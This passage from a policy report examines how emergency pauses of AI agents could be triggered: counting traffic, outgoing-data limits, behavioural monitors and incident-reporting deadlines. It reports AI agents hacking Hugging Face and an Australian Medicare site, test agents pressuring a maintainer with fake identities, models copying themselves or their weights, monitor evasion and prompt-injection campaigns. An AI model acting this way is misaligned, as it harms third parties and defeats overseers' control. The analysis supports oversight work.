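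Most of the accounts on Moltbook were poor evidence of agent activity. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that nothing limited how quickly a program could register accounts and that people could post while posing as agents.

Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts on the site. The site had 1.6 million accounts that week, so one person testing it may have created more than 60 per cent of them.

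Far fewer agents were active on Moltbook than the site claimed to have. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted 38,830 accounts that had posted by 8 February, after removing posts that appeared more than 1,000 times. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 that had posted or commented by 29 March. That is about 6 per cent of the 2.8 million agents claimed on Moltbook's homepage, as shown in a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

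Much of what the active accounts wrote was repetitive. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates and 16.1 per cent followed one of seven templates.

It is harder to work out how much of the activity came from people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. The method works as follows:

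1. List the intervals between an agent's posts.
2. Divide their standard deviation by their mean.
3. Treat a result below 0.5 as autonomous and a result above 1 as human-influenced.

Intervals of 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.2 hours give a score of about 0.04. Intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 3.7 and 12 hours have the same mean but give a score of about 1.2.

Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li traced six widely shared episodes, including the agents' supposed new religion, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

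The shares are rough estimates because a person can schedule posts at even intervals, and a long gap can make a regular agent look human. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap would score about 1.45 over 20 intervals. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, so the estimates depend on how the calculation treats that gap.

Li uses the shutdown to check the method. Afterwards, every agent needed a person's help to get a new login, and 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This supports the idea that irregular timing reflects human involvement, although it cannot confirm the label on any particular account.

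Some of the traffic was worrying, but this was not visible in the headline count. Four accounts produced about 32 per cent of all comments in Li's data, posting within fractions of a second of one another. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people bypassing the site's checks to run large spam and prompt-injection campaigns. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. Li cites an estimate by the Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6 per cent of Moltbook's content contained such instructions. A trigger would have had to detect that small share among many duplicates and empty accounts.

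### Brakes already in use

A rate limit is the simplest automatic trigger in everyday use. It caps how many requests an account can send in a given period and refuses the rest until the period ends. For example, researchers collecting data from Moltbook's API hit a limit of about 100 requests a minute. A rate limit doesn't require an estimate of normal traffic, and if it blocks legitimate requests by mistake, one customer has a short wait.

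Per-account rate limits don't cap total traffic if accounts are free. With a limit of 100 requests a minute, a thousand accounts that each stay just below it can together send nearly 100,000. A provider therefore also has to limit account creation, which Moltbook had not done.

Anomaly detection compares an account's activity with its own past behaviour. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends sending agents' tool calls through a gateway, a checkpoint that can inspect each one. He suggests watching for sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission denials. Repeated denials are the most interesting sign, because a busy but well-behaved agent should seldom keep requesting access it does not have. Sherlock also favours credentials that expire, which stop an agent after a set time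 even if no alarm goes off.

Higher prices can also curb agent activity, though more slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that on 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans to run OpenClaw, and that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. The Decoder attributes the change to the poor fit between flat fees and agents that run continuously. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic version, in which a surge among agents would first raise the cost of each transaction or slow the busiest agents. Only a wider breach would pause all non-essential activity.

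That scheme assumes a closed market in which one operator can observe every agent and control its access. The AI industry has no such operator, and a customer who reaches a limit at one company can move to another. OpenRouter comes closer than most, with more than 300 models from over 60 providers (Aubakirova and Midha, *State of AI*, 2025), but it handles only the traffic that developers choose to send through it.

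The means of stopping agents are just as scattered. Jason Rebholz, head of Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch would be "near impossible" today and compared the idea to shutting down the internet worldwide.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that shows which agent is acting and, ideally, who is responsible for it. With reliable identifiers, a provider could add up the activity of all the agents belonging to one owner, even if the owner split the work among several accounts. Counting by owner was useful in the case of Moltbook, because the number of owners was far harder to inflate than the number of agents, and comparing the two showed how little the agent count meant.

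There appears to be no reliable figure for the share of agents that carry an identifier, and OpenClaw shows why one would be hard to produce. It was the most-used app in OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026), with 13.7 trillion tokens, but that list covers only apps that agree to be tracked. OpenClaw works under its user's identity, and Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page in an index of AI coding tools, could not attribute any public output to it. A website may have no way to tell such an agent from its user.

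Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would work best where an operator can refuse entry to agents without an identifier, and less well on the open internet, where the agents most worth tracking would have the strongest reason to avoid having one.

Identifiers can also be stolen. Moltbook's database exposed about 1.5 million login tokens, and anyone holding one could act as the agent it belonged to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that weak verification combined with such leaks makes large-scale impersonation possible. Counting traffic by owner would then attribute the thief's traffic to the victim.

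### Which pause the counts could justify

A company can easily measure the requests and tokens it handles, and companies that charge by the token already have a reason to record them carefully. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because models divide text into tokens differently and there is no agreed rule for when an agent's session begins or ends. Even on a single site, outsiders can get very different totals. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* records 1.84 million Moltbook comments in the site's first 13 days or so, while Li analysed 447,043 from a 14-day period.

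Call counts are available within seconds, but a trigger can't fire until the surge is large enough to stand out from normal traffic. An account that normally makes ten tool calls an hour stands out as soon as it makes a thousand. The same thousand calls would barely change a large provider's total, so a trigger based on the total would fire late or miss the emergency.

New accounts are the easiest signal to fake, as Nagli's million registrations showed. Tokens and tool calls are harder to fake because someone has to pay for the model's work. But a vandal with stolen credentials could create a surge at someone else's expense, and Wiz found working credentials for OpenAI's API in private messages on Moltbook. An agent can also avoid notice by working slowly.

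An automatic trigger that monitors millions of accounts will inevitably make mistakes, but most would be small. OpenRouter serves more than five million developers. If it checked each developer's account every hour, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check, it would throttle about 120 developers a day by mistake. That would be acceptable if each developer waited a few minutes, but absurd if each false alarm paused the whole service.

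Traffic counts are best suited to the accidental emergencies for which Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. If agents keep prompting one another in a loop, for example, the surge is part of the problem. An automatic throttle on the accounts involved could be worth having now. A surge across a whole provider should at most prompt staff to investigate, since the most likely explanation is a popular product.

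### Traffic outside the count

Providers cannot count requests to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, when people run them on their own hardware. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trailed the frontier by about four months. If that gap holds, a trigger based on the leading companies' API traffic would cover the use of a dangerous new ability for about four months before people could run a comparable model themselves.

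Many users could make the shift without changing models. Open models already accounted for about 30 per cent of the tokens in the OpenRouter study that Empirical Economics of AI summarises. Those tokens can be counted only because the requests pass through a shared service, so a developer who moves the same model to a private machine drops out of the figures. A provider might record the move as a fall in activity.

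Developers' own use of their models is a more immediate gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test, so even a perfect count of customers' API traffic would have missed them. It would also miss Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents. Internal agents have the earliest access to new models and sometimes run with the usual safeguards turned off.

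## Can self-replication or escape be detected in time?

Internal agents are also best placed to copy the model they run on. A copy on someone else's machine would keep running after the developer had paused all its own systems, so a trigger has to fire before the copying finishes. The best chance to detect the copying is while the model's weights are leaving the developer's network. After that, the evidence is spread among companies that may not recognize it.

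An AI can escape without copying itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own chips, so OpenAI could still have stopped them by ending their runs. Self-replication puts a working copy on another machine, which the original operator may not be able to reach.

| Step | Observable trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | An account or program opens the weight files without a reason to | The company that stores the model |
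| Moving them | A very large transfer, or a connection to an unapproved address | The sending and receiving networks |
| Gaining computing power | A new cloud account and payment, or a break-in at a server with GPUs | Cloud providers, payment companies, the server's owner |
| Starting a copy | A new inference program that fills the GPUs' memory | The machine's owner |
| Keeping it running | Continued GPU use and network traffic that nobody can account for | The machine's owner or cloud provider |

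### What models have done in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the abilities needed for self-replication with a set of tasks called RepliBench. In one task a model must pass an identity check for a financial service, and in another it must buy computing from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of the 20 tasks. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time.

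The models were best at obtaining money and computing, and weaker at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence, undetected. If five steps each had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵), though a system that could retry failed steps would do better.

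Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the steps together by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. When refusals are excluded, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Neither had access to its own weights, so both copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

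These targets were easy because each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It weighs two studies from 2025, one mildly supporting the ability and one mildly against it, and finds that neither shows sustained replication against realistic obstacles. The Palisade experiment partly addresses that criticism because its copies made further copies, but it does not show that a model could do the same against a defended network.

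None of these results is evidence that a model has replicated itself outside a test. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that models showing such abilities in the laboratory typically failed in basic ways or did not escape detection. But researchers can induce models to try. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the comparison group. The rate in ordinary use is therefore unknown and may be very low.

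Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, and OpenAI tracked this ability under its own policy when deciding on releases. According to Air and colleagues, both companies have since dropped those conditions, even though success rates in tests have risen. Detecting attempts at replication matters more now that the ability no longer triggers a response before a model attempts it.

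### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The table also shows the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiment.

| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 hours |
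| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

These times assume the transfer uses the whole connection. Installing and starting the copy takes longer, and a complete replication in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes.

A trigger can fire before the transfer is complete. If it were set at 50 gigabytes, which is 5 per cent of the larger model, it would fire after 6 minutes and 40 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, or after 40 seconds at 10. Equipment that cuts the connection automatically would stop the transfer at either speed. Staff who took the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new rule allows for deciding whether an alert is false would be too late at 10 gigabits per second.

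The trigger should also keep a running total over weeks. A limit that reset each morning would have the same weakness as the stock market rule.

### Limits on outgoing data

Outgoing data is a clear trigger because network equipment can count the bytes, and the limit can be set relative to the size of the model. A training cluster seldom needs to send out anything large. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under such a rule, there is normally no unapproved traffic, just as there are normally no unauthorised accounts.

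Limiting how fast data can leave the area where a model's weights are stored can slow an escape even if detection fails. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting models against highly capable attackers, calls for hardware that enforces such a limit. At about 32 kilobytes per second, a 1-terabyte model would take a year to copy out. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 8,000 tokens per second, far too slow for a popular service. The standard suggests saving capacity by keeping data-heavy systems inside the protected area and removing unneeded text, such as a model's reasoning, before sending answers out.

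Inference servers are the hardest case because they have to send answers to customers. A service producing a million tokens a second would send 1 terabyte of ordinary text about every three days, so the total volume would reveal little. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) ("exfiltration" means taking data out without permission) recommends requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request. A message with no matching request could then trigger a pause immediately.

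That rule does not check whether the answer itself is genuine. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a detector that looks for responses the model should not have produced. It uses a type of running score called an e-process, which works broadly as follows:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each response, multiply the score by a factor that is larger when the response looks more suspicious. The designer sets the factors so that the score does not grow on average if the server is honest.
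3. Trip when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

With α set at 0.001, the detector trips at a score of 1,000. If the designer has described normal responses correctly, an honest server has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching that score and causing a false alarm, however many responses the detector checks. This limit applies to each detector separately, so 10,000 honest servers with one detector each could produce up to ten false alarms on average.

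In tests on four models, the detector quickly caught every simpler attempt but did not detect some very slow leaks within 250 responses. Leaking a whole model that slowly could be impractical, but a password or another small secret could still get out.

### After the weights have left

Once a copy is running elsewhere, the developer's limit on outgoing data can no longer help detect it, so someone else would have to notice the copy. Air and colleagues list network scanning, large file transfers, new inference programs and unusual GPU use as possible signs, but these are also routine at companies that work with AI.

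Starting extra copies of a model can be an agent's job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which agents have to keep an AI service available as demand changes, or while an automated process keeps shrinking it. In that setting, an extra copy becomes a useful signal if the agent exceeds a quota or ignores an instruction not to spread, so the machine's owner has to set those limits beforehand.

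The signal is even weaker for open-weight models, because nobody has to steal the weights. In some of the Palisade runs, agents downloaded them from Hugging Face without the researchers suggesting it. To the site, such a download would look much like any other. Barnett and colleagues warn that it is very hard to prevent people from using powerful weights once they are public.

Delay is more dangerous if the copies can make more copies. If every copy produced another each hour, a single copy would become 16 after four hours and more than 1,000 after ten. The Palisade results were well short of that. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked new targets, they succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second machine and 6 per cent at the third. Even so, Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion, which would leave plenty of time for repeated attempts.

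### Monitors that read what agents do

Behavioural monitors examine an agent's commands, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs that it is trying to leave its environment, so they can catch an attempt before any data moves. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is already an automatic pause, although it stops only one task.

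The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge because Anthropic's post does not give its miss rate. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers an earlier monitoring system that testers had tried to defeat. Three days after publication, the company clarified that the testers had tested one key component rather than the full system. A component's miss rate could be higher or lower than the whole system's, so it would be a poor basis for setting a trigger.

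Timely detection also depends on how much activity is monitored. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. It found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check past evaluations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

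The share of attempts that a monitor stops in time is

share of activity monitored live × share of monitored attempts flagged × share of flags that lead to a stop.

For example, a monitor that examines a fifth of all runs and flags 95 per cent of the attempts in them would catch 19 per cent of all attempts (0.2 × 0.95). Raising its detection rate to 99 per cent would increase that total only to 19.8 per cent, whereas extending the original monitor to every run would increase it to 95 per cent.

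If people decide whether to act on a flag, the last part of the formula depends on them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer. An automatic stop removes that problem at the start of a pause, but people could still wrongly dismiss a warning when deciding whether to restart.

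Anthropic's August risk report lists self-exfiltration as one of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. The company argues that it would detect an attempt. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is unconvinced, partly because Anthropic had failed to notice the unauthorised access during its tests. That is a fair criticism of how Anthropic monitors its evaluations, but it is weaker evidence about the theft of weights from the company's own clusters, where the block on outbound traffic provides a separate barrier.

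If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the version of the classifier used in training to avoid encouraging this.

### AISI's test runs of July 2026

A network alarm at AISI detected agents acting outside their instructions, but only after up to three days of activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

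In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. The evaluation had no live monitor of its own. AISI is now adding one that can flag or block actions as they happen.

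This was not an escape or a case of self-replication. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a rule that tripped when an agent reached the internet would have stopped every run that used that access. A data limit based on the size of a model probably would not have tripped, since messages and small pieces of code take up little space. A monitor with a clear list of permitted actions would have had a better chance of catching the incident.

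The results also show that a behavioural trigger could be reasonably precise where unsanctioned actions are fairly common. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of runs with such actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In AISI's 122 runs, it would flag about nine correctly and one by mistake. If only one run in 10,000 involved an unsanctioned action, fewer than 1 per cent of the monitor's flags would be correct.

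The rate in AISI's tests does not apply to ordinary use. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some tasks misled agents into believing they could not succeed within the rules. The runs also influenced one another through the accounts agents left behind. But those conditions are a good reason to put automatic triggers on high-risk tests first, where warnings are more likely to be real and stopping a run causes little disruption.

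### How the signals perform

The table applies the four tests to the main signals.

| Signal | Measurability | Timeliness | Spoofing | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing data above a limit | Good; bytes are easy to count | Good if the connection closes automatically | An insider could trip it with a large harmless file | Backups and approved moves between data centres |
| Outgoing message without a request | Good if the server keeps reliable records | Immediate | Someone with control of the server might alter its records | Software faults |
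| Behavioural monitor's flag | Fair; depends on how the operator defines an escape attempt | Good if the monitor runs live | A model might learn which actions trip it | Security tests that resemble real attacks |
| Copy running on an outside machine | Poor unless the owner tracks every model it runs | Usually too late to prevent the first copy | A vandal could start a harmless copy to cause alarm | Ordinary use of open-weight models |

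Outgoing data is the strongest of these candidate signals. False alarms would come mainly from legitimate transfers, which staff can approve in advance, and each one need only close a single connection until someone checks it. A developer could reasonably make that pause automatic now.

The counter has to be outside the agents' control. The agents that took over OpenAI's package store might have been able to switch off a trigger running on the same server. A limit built into separate network hardware would still have worked.

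## Can incident reports arrive fast enough to trigger a pause?

Incident reports usually arrive too late to start an emergency pause. Legal deadlines range from one to 15 days and start only when the company knows or believes that an incident has occurred. In the best-documented case of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later. Reports are more useful for deciding whether to continue a pause already under way.

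### What companies must report, and by when

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the EU AI Act's reporting rule for "high-risk" systems. Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. The last row shows the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

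| Text | Reportable event | Recipient | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Authority in the country where it occurred | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving the model | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
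| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that make this reasonable to believe | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
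| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | Covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Company becomes aware of the incident | 15 days |

The code's reporting period can start especially late, because a company may know about an attack before it knows that its own model was responsible. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have expired two weeks after the intrusion began.

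New York's test of reasonable belief is stricter. California's law and the version Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed for New York required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). If the reporting deadline starts only once a company is certain, the company can delay it by continuing to investigate.

The state laws also define "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A third category requires catastrophic harm. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins, so the developer might not have had to report either one. The federal bill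 might exempt both because it excludes testing and they began in internal evaluations. The code's category of serious cyber breaches fits them best.

A report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) finds that US state AI laws create duties to report, assess or disclose but no power to halt a system. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Even when the two-day reporting deadline applies, the authority could therefore act as late as nine days after the company noticed the problem.

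Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, either legal authority or technical capacity was missing, and for agents it was usually technical capacity. The percentages deserve some caution because they rest on a language model's judgements about what might have happened, but they suggest that faster reporting alone would often have changed little.

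### Where the 84 days went

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the blocks on a public website for Medicare statistics, read some non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

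After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past runs and found the break-in, which it had recorded internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 55 days |
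| From the record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to its first reading | Almost 36 hours |
| From the first reading to taking the website offline | About 4 days |

If a reporting duty had applied and its clock had started on 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen 58 days after the break-in, the code's five-day deadline on day 60, and a 15-day deadline on day 70. A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time before anyone notices a break-in, which was the longest stage here.

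OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That delay is a reason to send a short notice first, and Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report for cases like this. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and it now seems to agree that notice should come sooner. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company also promised to notify affected parties immediately in future.

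Other developers were slow too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations that dated back to April, and in September Google confirmed one from May. These delays of about three months or more are not directly comparable with the 84 days, because they end with a public statement and the 84 days end with a private email to the victim. Anthropic, like OpenAI, found its cases by reviewing old test runs, and reports will stay slow for as long as developers discover incidents this way.

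Some delay before publication is reasonable, because a victim needs time to fix a flaw before other attackers read about it. OpenAI's new disclosure framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A trigger would need a separate private channel, because a published notice would come too late.

### What a report adds to a sensor reading

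A network sensor at Services Australia might have recorded some odd requests to a statistics server. OpenAI explained by email that a model had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without a password. The company also listed what the model had read and offered a briefing. The agency's staff could then look for the flaw, confirm it and close it. They also learned that the model had apparently been looking for health statistics rather than patients' details, which affects how worried anyone should be.

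A report can also list someone to call. New York will require large developers to register three contacts who can answer the state's questions. At least one of them would need the authority to stop a model in an emergency pause.

Victims and developers often each have only part of the information needed to explain an incident. When Hugging Face published its notice, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. If it had also sent the times and network addresses from the attack to every large developer, each could have searched its own outgoing traffic for a match. A match would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the agents before they read its internal secrets three days later.

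Reports arrive fastest when the person who sees the problem works for the company that can stop it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model built for long tasks, then paused access after they saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring that follows a whole task. A developer could make such a pause semi-automatic by deciding beforehand which staff reports suspend access to the model until someone has reviewed them.

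### Reports that software could act on

Software could have done little with the Medicare email, which was free text in an inbox that also received hoaxes. California's official form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Only the date and the last answer are easy for a program to compare. The EU code asks for much more, including the chain of events and the company's recommendations to the authorities, but most of the answers would be prose.

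A first notice that a rule could read might contain:

- the model and version
- the type of incident, chosen from a fixed list
- a severity class
- the start time, and whether the incident is still going on
- the outside systems affected
- the name of a person who can stop the model

For a pause, the most important fact is whether the incident is still going on, and California's form has no question about this. A company could fill in these fields within hours and explain the incident later. Reporting under the code already happens in stages, with an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

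Severity is the hardest field to define. In the Medicare incident, an agent hacked a government server after being refused access, and its developer took weeks to notice. Services Australia rated the impact "low", and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the effects relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Those assessments were right about the data lost, but they mean the incident would not have triggered a rule that required a "high impact" report before a pause.

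The scale should therefore rate the agent's conduct separately from the damage. Unauthorised access to an outside system could have a fixed minimum rating even if nothing was lost. Two officials with the same records would then be more likely to choose the same rating, which the test of measurability requires. Current reports fail that test because the legal definitions depend on words such as "serious" and "materially".

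### One report, several reports, or confirmation

Pausing after a single severe report is the fastest option, but it can cause widespread disruption. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the government cited a demonstrated way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

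Officials made that decision, so it was not automatic. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was a mistake, because the government disclosed no specific finding. But a rule that triggers a pause after a single report could easily produce the same result. Such a rule would be safer if it paused only the model or test named in the report and accepted reports only from the developer, which has little reason to invent an emergency of its own.

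A rule could instead trigger a pause only after a cluster of similar reports. Suppose unrelated reports of one type arrive at random, averaging two a week. The table shows how often they would reach a weekly threshold by chance alone.

| Reports in a week needed to trip | False trips a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.06 |

Real reports would do worse because they don't arrive at random. OpenAI published six incident reports on 16 September, the day it introduced its disclosure framework, so a threshold of six reports would have been reached that day because of a publishing schedule. Reviews after the Hugging Face break-in also revealed several older incidents within a few weeks, so a cluster of reports may only mean that companies have started looking.

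Counting incidents by the date they happened would avoid this, but the count would rise only after the danger had passed. The EU code also lets a company add similar incidents to its first report, which can hide a real cluster, so a trigger should count incidents rather than reports. A trigger based on clusters is probably best suited to slow problems, such as a fault in a popular agent that harms one customer at a time.

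The third option is to let another signal start a short, narrow pause and use reports to decide whether to extend it. A late report does much less damage in this case because the activity has already stopped. A developer's first notice could confirm that an outgoing transfer was theft, or explain that it was a backup. However, the absence of a report should never end a pause by itself, because a real incident can go unreported for weeks. The Australian government had no report from OpenAI about the Medicare break-in for 84 days.

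### Reasons to stay silent

A company that expects a report to stop its business has a reason not to file one. If only money matters, silence is cheaper when

*q* × F < L

where *q* is the chance that someone else reveals the incident, F is the fine for failing to report it, and L is the loss from the pause. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the level above which those fines apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If a report would halt its whole business for a day, silence would be cheaper even if discovery were certain.

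H.R. 9917 would allow fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. The fine for a report filed 14 days late could therefore reach $28 million, about a day's revenue for a company taking in $10 billion a year. The Secretary would also have to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily. These fines would discourage concealment more than New York's would, but a long pause could still cost a company far more. A company that conceals an incident also risks lawsuits and lost trust, though it may fear the same if it reports.

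Attaching an automatic pause to reports makes this problem worse. A narrow pause would help, since suspending one test does a company little harm. The rule could also treat a developer that reports an incident first more leniently than one whose victim reports it first.

Aviation deals with the fear of punishment through a safe harbour, a promise of leniency for those who report. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names from the reports it shares. Such anonymous reports are useful for learning about hazards but would be a poor trigger for a pause, which requires knowing whose system to stop.

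The AI rules offer less protection. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and both states exempt reports from public records laws. State officials will publish only anonymised totals once a year. This secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents other developers from checking whether they have the same problem.

### Reports from victims and outsiders

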